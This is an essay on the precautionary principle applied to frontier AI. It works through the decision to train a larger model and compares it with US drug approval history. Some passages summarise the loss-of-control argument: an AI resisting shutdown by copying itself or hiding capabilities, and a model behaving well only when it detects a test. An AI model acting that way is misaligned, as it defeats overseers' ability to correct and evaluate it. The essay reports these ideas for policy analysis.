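# The precautionary principle and frontier AI, compared with drug and aircraft regulation

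## Where the precautionary principle comes from and what frontier AI is

Under the precautionary principle, lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off protection against serious harm. Governments first wrote the principle into environmental law and later applied it to food and public health. In the past few years, lawyers and philosophers have begun to ask what it would require of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence.

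Those companies train general-purpose models whose abilities nobody can fully list in advance, and some researchers fear that a future model could cause deaths on a very large scale. People who want such models regulated often cite clinical trials for drugs and airworthiness certification for aircraft, in which a firm must satisfy a public authority before it may sell its product. Whether either approach suits AI depends partly on which version of the precautionary principle is applied, because the versions require quite different things.

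### From German clean-air law to the European Commission

The precautionary principle took shape in West Germany in the 1970s, when scientists and officials were trying to explain why forests were dying and suspected air pollution. The European Environment Agency, in *Late lessons from early warnings*, traces it to the *Vorsorgeprinzip* ("foresight principle") of the German Clean Air Act of 1974. As elaborated in a 1985 report on the Act, the principle called for action before full proof of harm where the effects could be serious or irreversible, research to detect hazards early, and a check that the costs of prevention were not out of proportion to the likely benefits.

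According to Aronson's *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle*, the idea began to appear in English-language documents in 1982. Ministers from North Sea countries adopted it for marine pollution in 1987, and in 1990 they promised to act on certain persistent poisons "even where there is no scientific evidence to prove a causal link".

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) extended the idea to the environment as a whole, but in much more guarded words. Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The duty does not cover damage that is both minor and reversible, nor does it require measures that are not cost-effective. States are to apply the approach "according to their capabilities".

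In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists met at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation, and agreed on a stronger version of the principle than Rio's. Their statement, which the organisers published as the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not, and drops the reference to cost-effectiveness. It calls for precautionary measures outright, whereas the Rio text only rules out an excuse for delay. It also places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, not on the public. The statement had no legal force, but it became the usual reference point for people who want a demanding version of the principle.

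The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is the most detailed of these texts, since officials wrote it as guidance for using the principle and partly to stop governments from using it as disguised protectionism. Before invoking the principle, decision-makers must identify a possible harmful effect, evaluate the available science as completely as they can, and find the risk too uncertain to determine. Any measure they take should be proportionate, consistent with measures in similar cases, and open to revision as the science develops. They must also examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. A total ban is sometimes the only possible response, though in other cases it would be disproportionate. Doing nothing can also be legitimate, because the Commission regarded the acceptable level of risk as a political question.

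### Harm, evidence and action

These texts differ, but they share a structure. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, take this structure from the philosopher Neil Manson, who found three parts in every version: a harm the activity might cause, a state of knowledge about whether it would cause that harm, and a remedy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives a formula by Alan Randall, in which the response should be stronger than some level R once the evidence for a threat passes some level E and the threat is graver than some level T.

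Most disputes about the principle are over where to set these three values. The Rio wording set the threshold of harm (T) high, at serious or irreversible damage, and limited the remedy (R) to cost-effective measures. The Wingspread participants lowered T to any harm and left R open. The Commission tied T to the level of protection a society has chosen and asked for a scientific evaluation before any remedy.

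E, the level of evidence required, is the hardest to set. Turner and Hartzell point out that if regulators demand strong evidence, the principle no longer applies to the uncertain cases it was invented for. If a mere possibility of harm is enough, the principle applies to nearly everything, including the precautions themselves. This is the basis of the objection that the principle leads to paralysis.

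The term "precautionary measure" is also ambiguous. Turner and Hartzell distinguish four kinds: abstaining from the activity, making the harm less likely, reducing its size, and preparing to repair it. For an AI developer, these might mean, respectively, not training the model, training it under tighter security and with more safety tests, restricting who may use it, and carrying insurance. So two people can both favour precaution towards AI but disagree about whether anyone should build the next model.

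The usual division into weak and strong forms follows from the same three parts. A weak form permits protective action on incomplete evidence, while a strong form forbids the activity until someone has shown it to be safe. The Rio wording is the standard example of a weak form. Turner and Hartzell observe that a company can comply with it while taking no precautions at all, provided it does not offer scientific uncertainty as its justification. Julian Morris's definition, which *Weak and Strong Interpretations of the Precautionary Principle* (2022) reproduces, is at the strong end. It says to "take no action unless you are certain that it will do no harm", a test that hardly any human activity would pass. The Wingspread statement is well towards the strong end but does not go that far. Many other definitions fall in between. *Precautions & nature* counts at least twenty mutually incompatible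 definitions, so an argument that defeats one version may not affect another.

### Who has to prove what

Weak and strong forms of the precautionary principle differ in who bears the burden of proof. Under a weak form, the regulator must still produce some evidence that an activity is dangerous, though less than full proof. A strong form moves the burden to the developer, who must show that the activity is safe before it can go ahead.

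On the more sensible reading of the strong form, the proponent has to demonstrate safety up to some threshold, just as an opponent would otherwise have to demonstrate harm up to some threshold. Critics have objected that reversing the burden of proof would halt all progress because nobody can prove a thing perfectly safe, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a misconception. The threshold reading avoids the objection, but it leaves the rule "the developer must show the model is safe" incomplete until somebody specifies how safe the model must be and what kind of evidence is needed.

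Some arrangements divide the burden of proof. The German Federal Environment Agency (Umweltbundesamt) describes one in which plausible or serious indications of a risk are enough at first, and whoever causes the risk must then refute them. In the European Union, consumers or public authorities ordinarily have to show that a product is dangerous, but makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives have to show that their products are safe before selling them. The European Commission allowed regulators to shift the burden for other products case by case but declined to make this a general rule.

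Who bears the burden of proof also affects how much anyone learns about a product's risks. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri argues, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a firm has a reason to study its product if it must prove the product safe, but may prefer not to if the product is presumed safe. This matters more than usual for AI because the developer holds the model and most of the information about how it behaves.

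### What a frontier model is

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, such as the most capable models behind ChatGPT and Claude. It is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, the developer runs vast amounts of text and other data through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that it predicts the data better. In further training, the developer rewards correct solutions to problems and desired behaviour. Engineers don't program the resulting abilities individually, so the developer has to test the model to learn what it can do.

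Scaling means making models more capable by using more computation, data and training. The usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A network with one trillion weights trained on ten trillion tokens would then take about 6 × 10¹² × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁵, operations.

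Legislators like this number because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and many laws use it to define which models they cover. But it is only a rough guide to danger, because better methods can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations. Developers can forecast fairly well how accurately a larger model will predict text, but they are much worse at forecasting which specific skills it will gain. So before a training run there is no direct evidence about the finished model, and E has to be based on smaller models and theory.

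### The harms people fear, and how far experts disagree

Three dangers dominate the discussion. A model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, it might carry out or assist a serious cyberattack, or its operators might lose control of it. With weapons and deliberate cyberattacks, a person intends the harm, and testers can partly assess the risk by measuring how well the model does relevant tasks.

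*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) gives the standard argument for how loss of control could happen, which owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Developers cannot easily specify human aims precisely enough for a machine to pursue them as intended. Whatever goal a system pursues, it will usually achieve more of it by staying switched on. A sufficiently capable system would therefore have a reason to resist being turned off, even without malice or consciousness, perhaps by copying itself elsewhere or hiding what it can do. The argument is theoretical and shows that loss of control is possible, but not how likely it is.

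Druzin and colleagues find no scientific consensus on how likely AI is to threaten human survival. They report that most experts who warn of this outcome say that nobody can rule it out, not that it is probable. In a 2022 survey they cite, over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That is a surprisingly high share for any industry's own experts, but it is a minority, and the survey predates the models now in question.

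Druzin and colleagues think this is enough to trigger the principle. They argue that the possible harm is so large that uncertainty cannot excuse inaction, and conclude that international law obliges states to regulate. In a post from early 2025, Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas, agreed that the harm is grave enough but doubted that the evidence reaches the threshold most versions of the principle require, because experts disagree so strongly.

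The two sides differ over E, which the older texts partly address. Under the Commission's guidelines, decision-makers can act even when scientists disagree, because they should take due account of a minority view if the scientists who hold it are credible and reputable. But they must also evaluate the actual evidence, and merely stating that the risk is above zero would not meet that requirement. The principle is easier to apply to AI help with weapons and cyberattacks than to loss of control, because testers can measure more of what matters in those cases.

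### The points at which a rule could apply

A rule could apply at several points in a model's life. The earliest is before training, when the developer has a plan and chips but no model. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, contained such a rule. Druzin and colleagues quote a clause that would have required developers, before training a model, to have the ability to shut it down fully. During training, which can last for months, a rule could require tests on intermediate versions and a halt if the results look bad. A rule could also apply after training, when employees may use the model for programming and research before anyone outside the company sees it.

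Developers normally release a model to the public through an app or a programming interface and keep the weights on machines they control. They can then watch for misuse, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. If a developer releases the weights, anyone can download the model, run it privately and remove its safeguards with further training, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

A rule that begins at public release would miss some of the harm. Thieves could steal a model's weights as soon as they are valuable. A model at work inside a company may have access to its code and computers, and could do damage before release if it acts against its operators' wishes. If the loss-of-control argument is right, the danger could even arise during training or testing. A drug still in development, by contrast, threatens hardly anyone except the people in its trials.

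### Approval and its two errors

Under approval regulation, a firm must test a product, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. This turns the strong form of the precautionary principle into an administrative procedure. The Commission explained that, for drugs, pesticides and food additives, the legislature treats a substance as hazardous until the business has done the scientific work to show otherwise. Until then, nobody may authorise its use except for testing.

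Whoever makes such decisions can make two kinds of error, wrongful approval, which lets a harmful product through, and wrongful rejection, which holds back a good one. These names are safer than the statistical terms "type I error" and "type II error", because which is which depends on the hypothesis being tested. Asbestos shows how much harm a missed danger can do. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, described the harmful effects of the dust in 1898, but the government did not decide to ban white asbestos until 1998. By then, the European Environment Agency reported, asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in the United Kingdom.

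All fourteen of the agency's case studies are about dangers that authorities overlooked or underestimated. The editors also looked for precautions that had proved needless, and asked industry representatives for examples, but found none they considered robust. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the editors had chosen their cases from well-known hazards, and wrongful rejections are hard to document. A product that never reached the market leaves no record of the good it would have done.

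How cautious a regulator should be depends on how the harm from wrongly approving a product compares with the harm from wrongly rejecting it. If wrongful approval does 99 times as much harm, rejection has the lower expected harm once the chance that the product is dangerous exceeds one in a hundred. A trial can give a usable estimate of that chance for many drugs, but there is no agreed way to estimate the chance of losing control of an AI model that nobody has trained yet.

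## Deciding whether to train a larger model under the precautionary principle

Suppose a developer has the chips and data to train a larger model than any it has built. It can train the model now, wait a year for a better safety test, or never train it. Different versions of the precautionary principle recommend different options. A worked example shows where they differ, using invented numbers because nobody has measured the real ones.

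A safe model is worth 100 and a dangerous one is worth −10,000, counting the effects on everyone, not only the developer. Never training is worth 0. A safe model that arrives a year late is worth 10% less, or 90. The test catches 90% of dangerous models but wrongly rejects 10% of safe ones, and the developer abandons any model that fails. Two simplifying assumptions make waiting look better than it might be: the developer can run the test before the model is able to do harm, say on early versions during training, and no rival trains an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

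### The expected values

To get the expected value of an option, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, the options are worth:

- Training now: 100(1 − p) − 10,000p
- Waiting: 0.9 × 90(1 − p) − 0.1 × 10,000p, or 81(1 − p) − 1,000p
- Never training: 0

At a 2% chance of danger, training now is worth 98 − 200, or −102, and waiting is worth about 79 − 20, or 59. At a 0.1% chance, training now is worth about 90 and waiting about 80, because the test then mostly causes delay and rejects good models.

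| Chance of danger | Train now | Wait, test catches 90% | Wait, test catches 50% | Never train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 80 | 76 | 0 |
| 2% | −102 | 59 | −21 | 0 |
| 10% | −910 | −27 | −427 | 0 |

Training now and waiting are equally good at a chance of about 0.21%, or one in 475. Waiting and never training are equally good at about 7.5%. Between those two points, a developer who goes by expected value should wait.

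That result depends heavily on the test, because delay is valuable only for what the developer learns from it. If the test catches only half of dangerous models, waiting at 2% is worth −21. If the year produces no test and the developer then trains anyway, waiting is worth −112, which is worse than training at once.

The figure of −21 also depends on the developer training every model that passes, which would be a mistake. A pass on the weak test lowers the chance of danger from 2% to about 1.1%, but training a year late is worthwhile only if that chance is below about 0.9%. A sensible developer would therefore not train even after a pass, and would gain nothing from the delay. A pass on the better test lowers the chance to about 0.23%, which is low enough to justify training.

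Deciding by expected value is demanding in practice because the developer has to quantify the danger before training, find out how often the test wrongly passes a model and how often it wrongly fails one, and bind itself to drop a model that fails.

### What the strong principle and maximin would require

Under a strong form of the principle, the outcome depends on how safe the developer must show the model to be. The economist Kim Kaivanto, in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, points out that the most extreme version, read literally, sets a standard of proof of 100%, higher than a criminal conviction requires. The test misses one dangerous model in ten, so the developer could never meet that standard.

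Suppose instead that a regulator will accept a one in 1,000 chance that a model is dangerous. If that chance is 2% before testing, passing the test lowers it to 0.23%, which is still too high. Passing a second, equally good test with unrelated errors lowers it to about 0.025%, and training can go ahead. Unrelated errors are hard to ensure, though, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test might pass both.

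Under maximin, the developer chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Training now and waiting have the same worst outcome, −10,000, because the test may miss a dangerous model. The worst outcome of never training is 0. A developer following maximin would therefore never train, even if the chance of danger were one in a billion. Maximin also ranks training now and waiting equally, although the test makes disaster ten times less likely, because the rule doesn't take probability into account.

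Nobody should use maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, for every decision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a choice between one option that yields 7 or 6 and another that yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5, even if the 15 is 99% likely.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2004) restricts maximin to cases that meet three conditions taken from John Rawls: the decision-makers lack probabilities or have good reason to doubt them, they care little about potential gains, and they face unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner's 2006 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, adds that the outcomes must be realistic and specifies that the gains are those above the minimum that maximin guarantees.

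Gardiner thinks climate change meets the conditions, partly because stabilising emissions would cost an estimated 2% of world production. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Gardiner quotes, worked out that such a loss would delay the doubling of income per head in the United States from 2060 to 2062.

It is harder to say that AI meets the conditions for using maximin. In the example, the chance of danger is a known 2%, so maximin does not apply. For a real model, nobody knows the chance, at least of losing control of it, and the death of millions is clearly unacceptable. The difficult condition is that we must care little about the gains we give up. Anyone who expects larger models to cure diseases will care a great deal about what the world loses by never training them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a different reading of this condition by Aldred, on which some outcomes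 are so bad that no gain can make up for them. Human extinction might well be such an outcome.

The philosopher Jeroen Hopster finds that scholars who agree on little else about the precautionary principle agree that the threat must be a realistic possibility. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists David Resnik's tests for a plausible threat, which include coherence, explanatory power and analogy with known cases. By these tests, the argument that people could lose control of an AI system is coherent but has little precedent.

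Gardiner remarks that critics who think they are refuting the precautionary principle are often only denying that its conditions hold. That describes much of the dispute over AI. *There is no core to precaution* instead criticizes the whole approach. It argues that no single decision rule can capture people's intuitions about precaution, and that a handful of practices from navigation match them better.

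A related rule, minimax regret, gives some weight to lost benefits. Regret is the difference between the outcome the developer got and the best it could have got had it known the truth. Never training has a maximum regret of 100, compared with 10,000 for either training now or waiting, so this rule also favors never training. But if a safe model were worth 20,000, minimax regret would favor training now, while maximin would still favor never training. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret for this reason, while Sven Ove Hansson replies that taking precautions means avoiding the worst case.

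### What waiting is worth

Waiting has value in the example because the developer learns something before doing anything irreversible. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this value in 1974, using the case of wilderness land. Nobody can restore the land after building on it, but an owner who waits can still build next year if preservation turns out to be worth little. Building now therefore gives up the chance to decide with better information. Economists call the value of that chance quasi-option value.

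If the chance of danger is 2% and there is no prospect of a test, the developer should not train, which is worth 0. The prospect of a test raises the value of the developer's position to 59, so the chance to learn is worth 59. A perfect test would raise this to 88. Waiting for the test would be better than giving up even if the delay destroyed much more of the model's value, up to about 77%.

In 2000, Christian Gollier and colleagues extended the analysis to cases where today's actions irreversibly add to later risk, as emissions do. They found that greater scientific uncertainty can justify tighter limits early on, but it does not always do so. Kaivanto explains that, for harmful substances that accumulate, the result holds if people's prudence (how much more they set aside when the future becomes less certain) is at least twice their aversion to risk, or if the risks have a certain form.

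This reasoning also casts doubt on a decision never to train the larger model. A developer that declines to train this year can change its mind later, so ruling out training permanently gives up the chance to learn and has no advantage over waiting. Waiting has option value only if research accompanies it, so in practice the developer would hold off, fund work to improve the test, and state in advance what result would let it proceed.

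### Whether precaution forbids every choice

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that a precautionary rule ends up "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between", as quoted by Druzin and colleagues. For a developer, training now might cause a disaster, while never training might leave people to die of diseases that the model would have helped to cure. Waiting might also leave some of those people to die, and might let a less careful rival take the lead. If any threat of serious harm calls for precaution, the principle forbids all three options.

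Ethics Unwrapped raises this objection to precaution for AI, arguing that restrictions could hold back work such as vaccine development and the prediction of protein structures. It also reports Sunstein's guess that people overlook the problem because of loss aversion, which means they mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. On this account, they notice the harm a new technology might do and play down its benefits.

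The philosopher Daniel Steel has replied that a usable version of the principle has to be proportional, meaning both consistent and efficient. A consistent version does not recommend against the same precaution it recommends. An efficient version favors the least costly of the precautions it can consistently recommend.

One version of the precautionary principle is "act if there is a scientifically credible way for an activity to kill millions". Under this version, the developer should not train the larger model untested if someone has a credible account of how it could do that. The same version would rule out waiting only if an equally credible account showed that a year's delay could kill millions, and losing 10% of the model's benefits is a far smaller harm. It therefore allows waiting. It might also allow a permanent ban, but a ban would give up more of those benefits, so waiting is more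 efficient if the test gives enough protection.

This reply succeeds, but only if the precautionary principle requires more than a bare possibility of catastrophe. People who fear AI must then meet that requirement too when they argue that it is dangerous.

Others reply that irreversible harm deserves special weight. A developer that waits can still train the model later, but one that loses control of a model may never regain it. Patients who die during a year of waiting are also an irreversible loss, so irreversibility alone can't decide the question. Human extinction would be a much larger loss, and it would also remove every later chance to correct the mistake.

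Critics who cite *Laws of Fear* against all precaution towards AI tend to leave out that Sunstein supports some precautions. Sunstein (2006) argued in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* that precautions against the worst case make sense when catastrophe is possible, partly because politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits in the distant future. Druzin and colleagues add that he accepts a large margin of safety where nobody can assign probabilities, and asks only that regulators choose the cheapest way to achieve their goal.

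### Counting the cost of lost innovation

Since 2013 a group of European companies has promoted an "innovation principle" alongside the precautionary principle. It says officials considering a new rule should fully assess and address its effect on innovation. Kaivanto argues that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible, because both involve finite losses that a regulator can compare. The strong forms conflict, because each treats one value as too important to trade for anything else.

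Kaivanto shows this with signal detection theory, a method for deciding how much evidence should trigger a response when the evidence is noisy. The regulator should stop a model if the evidence is at least L times as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a safe one, where

L = (chance of safe ÷ chance of dangerous) × (cost of wrongful rejection ÷ cost of wrongful approval).

For the developer who has waited a year, at a 2% chance of danger, L is 49 × 90/10,000, or about 0.44, so the regulator should stop the model even if the evidence leans somewhat towards safety. At a 0.1% chance, L is about 9, and the regulator should stop the model only if the evidence of danger is strong.

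A dangerous model is 0.11 times as likely as a safe one to pass the better test, which is below the threshold of 0.44, so a model that passes may go ahead. For the test that catches only half of dangerous models, the ratio is 0.56, which is above the threshold, so the regulator should stop the model whatever the test shows. Kaivanto interprets the weak precautionary principle to mean that when no available result could change the decision to stop, there is no reason to postpone protection until the results come in. The weak innovation principle covers the opposite case, in which no available result would justify stopping. In cases between these two, the regulator waits and monitors.

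The formula also helps to explain why the debate is polarised. The less a test can distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, the more the answer depends on the costs and prior probabilities people start with. If the public does not trust the tests at all, even a small disagreement about those costs or probabilities can lead one group to favour a ban and another to favour no restrictions.

Kaivanto's method requires a list of the ways people might use a product and how bad each mistake would be. For a general-purpose model, that list has no end. Kaivanto concludes that regulators can use the method for particular applications, in a limited trial known as a regulatory sandbox, but not for the general-purpose model itself. The developer in the example, however, has to decide about the model itself.

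Castro and McLaughlin (2019) argue against the precautionary principle in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. They say most innovations are beneficial and pose modest, reversible risks, so governments should generally wait for specific problems and then fix them. The ten harms they attribute to the principle include slower development, higher prices, less economic growth and weaker national security. They cite a forecast that AI could raise world output by 14% by 2030. They also argue that requiring trials before release would be especially burdensome for machine learning, because systems that change often might need repeated approval.

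The best evidence they cite that precaution can do harm is research suggesting that genetically modified crops could have saved thousands of people who died of malnutrition in African countries that delayed approval. If the research is right, these delays were wrongful rejections.

Most of Castro and McLaughlin's examples from AI are technologies such as delivery robots, self-driving lorries and facial recognition. They grant that precaution makes sense for nuclear power, because mistakes there can be catastrophic. So they and their opponents disagree less about the principle than about whether the risks of a larger model are more like those of a delivery robot or a nuclear reactor. Their evidence on this is little more than quotations from two AI specialists, one of whom compared the chance of a scientist building a murderous AI to that of someone accidentally building the space station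 from Lego. They also wrote more than three years before ChatGPT's release.

Castro and McLaughlin's remedy would hold the operators of an AI system responsible for harm, not its developers, so a developer would have little financial reason to count the possible loss of 10,000. Making developers fully liable would help only up to the point of bankruptcy. If the developer could lose at most 1,000, then at a 2% chance of danger, training now would be worth 78 to it and waiting about 77. It would have a slight reason to train at once, although that choice is worth −102 for everyone together.

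### Whether governments must step in

If the developer's interests differ from everyone else's, someone other than the developer may have to set the rule. Druzin and colleagues argue that governments already have a legal duty to do so. They claim that precaution is now a general principle of international law, beyond environmental law, and connect it to the right to life, which obliges states to protect people from private companies and natural hazards as well as from state officials. The UN Human Rights Committee extends that duty to "reasonably foreseeable threats", and in a case against Australia it considered a rise in sea level 10 to 15 years away. The European Court of Human Rights has required states to license and supervise dangerous activities.

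In the example, this would mean that the state could not leave the decision to the developer, but would have to assess the risk and set up some system of licensing and supervision. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to later work, so their argument does not determine whether the developer should wait or never train the model. They think developers should have to understand a product's dangers before selling it, though they concede that reversing the burden of proof does not have enough international support.

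The argument is weakest where it moves from known hazards to a disputed one. The European cases concerned hazards such as a waste site and a reservoir, where everyone understood how people could die. The Committee's explicit endorsement of precaution concerns environmental damage. The principle's legal status is also unsettled. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general law.

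The more modest claim that states *may* act has firmer support. In a dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body ruled that a government setting health policy can rely in good faith on the views of a respected minority of scientists. A government that ordered the developer to wait could use that reasoning against a trade complaint.

### When nobody knows the probability

The example assumes a 2% chance, but nobody knows the figure for a real model. The developer doesn't need an exact figure, only whether the chance is below 0.21%, above 7.5% or in between. Waiting is best anywhere between those two thresholds, and the higher one is about 36 times the lower.

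The developer can also do this calculation when experts disagree. Suppose it gives 90% weight to optimists, who put the chance at 0.1%, and 10% weight to pessimists, who put it at 10%. The weighted average is 1.09%, which makes training now worth about −10 and waiting worth about 69. Even a little trust in the pessimists is enough to justify waiting, because the harm they fear is so large.

Someone who finds such averages arbitrary can use a range of probabilities instead. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) counts a rule called Γ-maximin among the formal expressions of precaution. The rule scores each option by its lowest expected value across all the probabilities one takes seriously, and picks the option with the highest score. For a range from 0.1% to 5%, training now scores −405, waiting 27 and never training 0, so the developer should wait. If the range extends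 to 10%, waiting scores −27 and the developer should never train, so whoever chooses the range largely decides the outcome.

The size of a disaster matters as much as its probability. If the loss from a dangerous model were 10 million instead of 10,000, never training would be better than waiting once the chance of danger exceeded about one in 12,000. There is no agreed figure for the loss from human extinction, and any estimate depends heavily on how much weight future generations receive. Gardiner cites a calculation that, at a discount rate of 5% a year, losing all the real estate in Denmark, worth about $238 billion, in 500 years would count as a loss of $6 today. When the possible harm is enormous, expected value can become as rigid as maximin, because even a tiny probability of that harm can rule out training. A developer therefore has to decide how unlikely a danger must be before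 it can be ignored.

Finally, the quality of the test is uncertain. Testers can estimate how often it rejects safe models by running it on models that have been used for a long time without causing harm. To estimate how often it catches dangerous models, they need dangerous models to run it on. They can deliberately train small models to misbehave, but nobody can be sure that a test that catches those will catch a larger model whose faults arose by accident. If the chance of danger is 2% and the developer trains every model that passes, waiting is worse than giving up when the test catches fewer than about 60% of dangerous models. The developer might not find out that the catch rate is this low until a dangerous model has passed.

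## Drug approval and clinical trials

Unlike the AI developer in that example, drug regulators can let a few people take a medicine and record what happens to them before deciding whether millions may take it. Regulators in the United States gained the power to require this only after two disasters.

### From removing bad drugs to approving new ones

Under the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, a company could sell a medicine without the government's permission. Officials could act only once a drug was on the market, and they had to prove in court that it was adulterated or falsely labelled. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in 1911 by ruling that it covered false claims about a drug's ingredients but not about what the drug could cure.

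In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug that patients had taken safely as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. According to historians at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance before production began. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* reports that the medicine killed 105 patients. The law at the time did not require toxicity tests. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* explains that the ingredients were what the company had said they were, and that the company's only offence was calling the product an "elixir", a name reserved for medicines containing ethanol.

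Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. But an application took effect after 60 days unless the agency objected, so an overworked or inattentive regulator would approve a drug by default.

In 1957, the West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative, and many women took it for morning sickness. More than 10,000 children worldwide were born with severe malformations, most visibly of the arms and legs. In September 1960, an American company applied to the FDA to sell the drug in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more, which stopped the application from taking effect. She had still not approved it when Grünenthal withdrew the drug in November 1961.

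Review before sale succeeded in keeping thalidomide off the American market. But while Kelsey was holding up the application, the American company gave more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors, supposedly for research. It needed no permission for this, and many of the doctors kept poor records. The FDA later identified 17 affected births in the United States.

The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 gave the FDA control over drug trials in people and required researchers to obtain patients' consent in most cases. Companies now needed the agency's approval to sell a new drug, whereas before they could sell it if the agency did not object. They also had to provide "substantial evidence" that the drug worked. That requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, partly because he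 thought they charged high prices for products of doubtful value, and the thalidomide disaster gave him the votes he needed.

In 1906 the burden of proof lay with the government, but by 1962 the company had to prove that its drug was both safe and beneficial. Requiring proof of benefit goes further than most strong versions of the precautionary principle, which are concerned with harm. The requirement makes sense for medicines because a useless drug can do harm by taking the place of one that works.

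### From animal tests to the pharmacy

A company normally begins by testing a new molecule on animals to look for toxic effects and choose a safe first dose for people. Since 2022 the law has also allowed substitutes such as tests on human cells. The company then files an investigational new drug application with the FDA, which contains the test results, a description of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the first trial. The company must wait 30 days, during which the FDA can put the trial on hold. An ethics committee must also approve the plan.

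A company needs the regulator's permission before it first tests a drug on a volunteer, years before it can sell the drug. This requirement also lets the regulator know who is testing what. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, count this among the conditions that make drug approval workable, and ask whether AI meets them.

Trials on people then proceed in three phases. The table gives the usual number of participants in each phase and the success rates that the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, published in 2021 for drugs in development between 2011 and 2020.

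| Stage | People tested | Main question | Share that go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 20–100, often healthy | What dose can people tolerate? | 52% |
| Phase II | Up to several hundred patients | Does the drug seem to work, and at what dose? | 29% |
| Phase III | 300–3,000 patients | Does it work, and what harm does it do? | 58% |
| Application | None | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 91% |

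Multiplying the four rates gives about 8%, so roughly 12 of every 13 drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. The FDA rejects few of these drugs. Most fail earlier, most often in Phase II, when the company first gets serious evidence on whether its drug works.

If Phase III goes well, the company submits an application with its trial and manufacturing data, which FDA staff usually take 10 to 12 months to review. They accept some side effects, since every drug has them. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide for companies, explains that a drug is safe if its benefits outweigh its risks under the conditions described on its label. A more dangerous drug may therefore need a larger and more certain benefit. The label names the disease, the dose and the known hazards, so the FDA judges the drug for a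 particular use rather than the molecule in general. Doctors may still prescribe the drug for other purposes, but the company generally may not promote it for them.

After approval, the FDA can require further studies, known as Phase IV trials. It also collects reports of side effects, inspects factories, and can change the label or have the drug taken off the market.

The process from discovery to approval typically takes 10 to 15 years, according to the US National Academies of Sciences. Estimates of the cost vary widely. Sertkaya and colleagues (2024) put the average at $879 million per approved drug, including failures and the cost of tying up money for so long. The consultancy Deloitte's figure for 20 of the largest companies in 2024 was about $2.2 billion. FDA review takes only about a year, and Carpenter and Ezell point out that the main cost of approval regulation comes from the experiments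 before the decision. Companies would run some of these experiments anyway, but a regulator that is harder to convince than their own managers gives them a reason to run more.

### What makes a trial informative

When a patient recovers after taking a new drug, the doctor learns very little about whether the drug works. Many patients recover without treatment, some feel better because they expect to, and a doctor who hopes the drug works may notice successes more than failures. A trial needs a control group, which gets a placebo or an existing treatment, so that researchers can see what would have happened without the drug.

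The two groups must also be alike. If doctors choose who gets the drug, they may give it to healthier patients or to the most desperate. Random assignment prevents this and, in a large enough trial, also balances differences that nobody thought to measure. Blinding, which means not telling patients and doctors who is getting the drug, keeps their expectations from influencing the results.

Researchers also have to say in advance which outcome they will measure and how they will analyse it. If they test a useless drug on 20 unrelated outcomes, and each has a 5% chance of showing an effect by luck, there is a 64% chance that the drug will appear to affect at least one of them.

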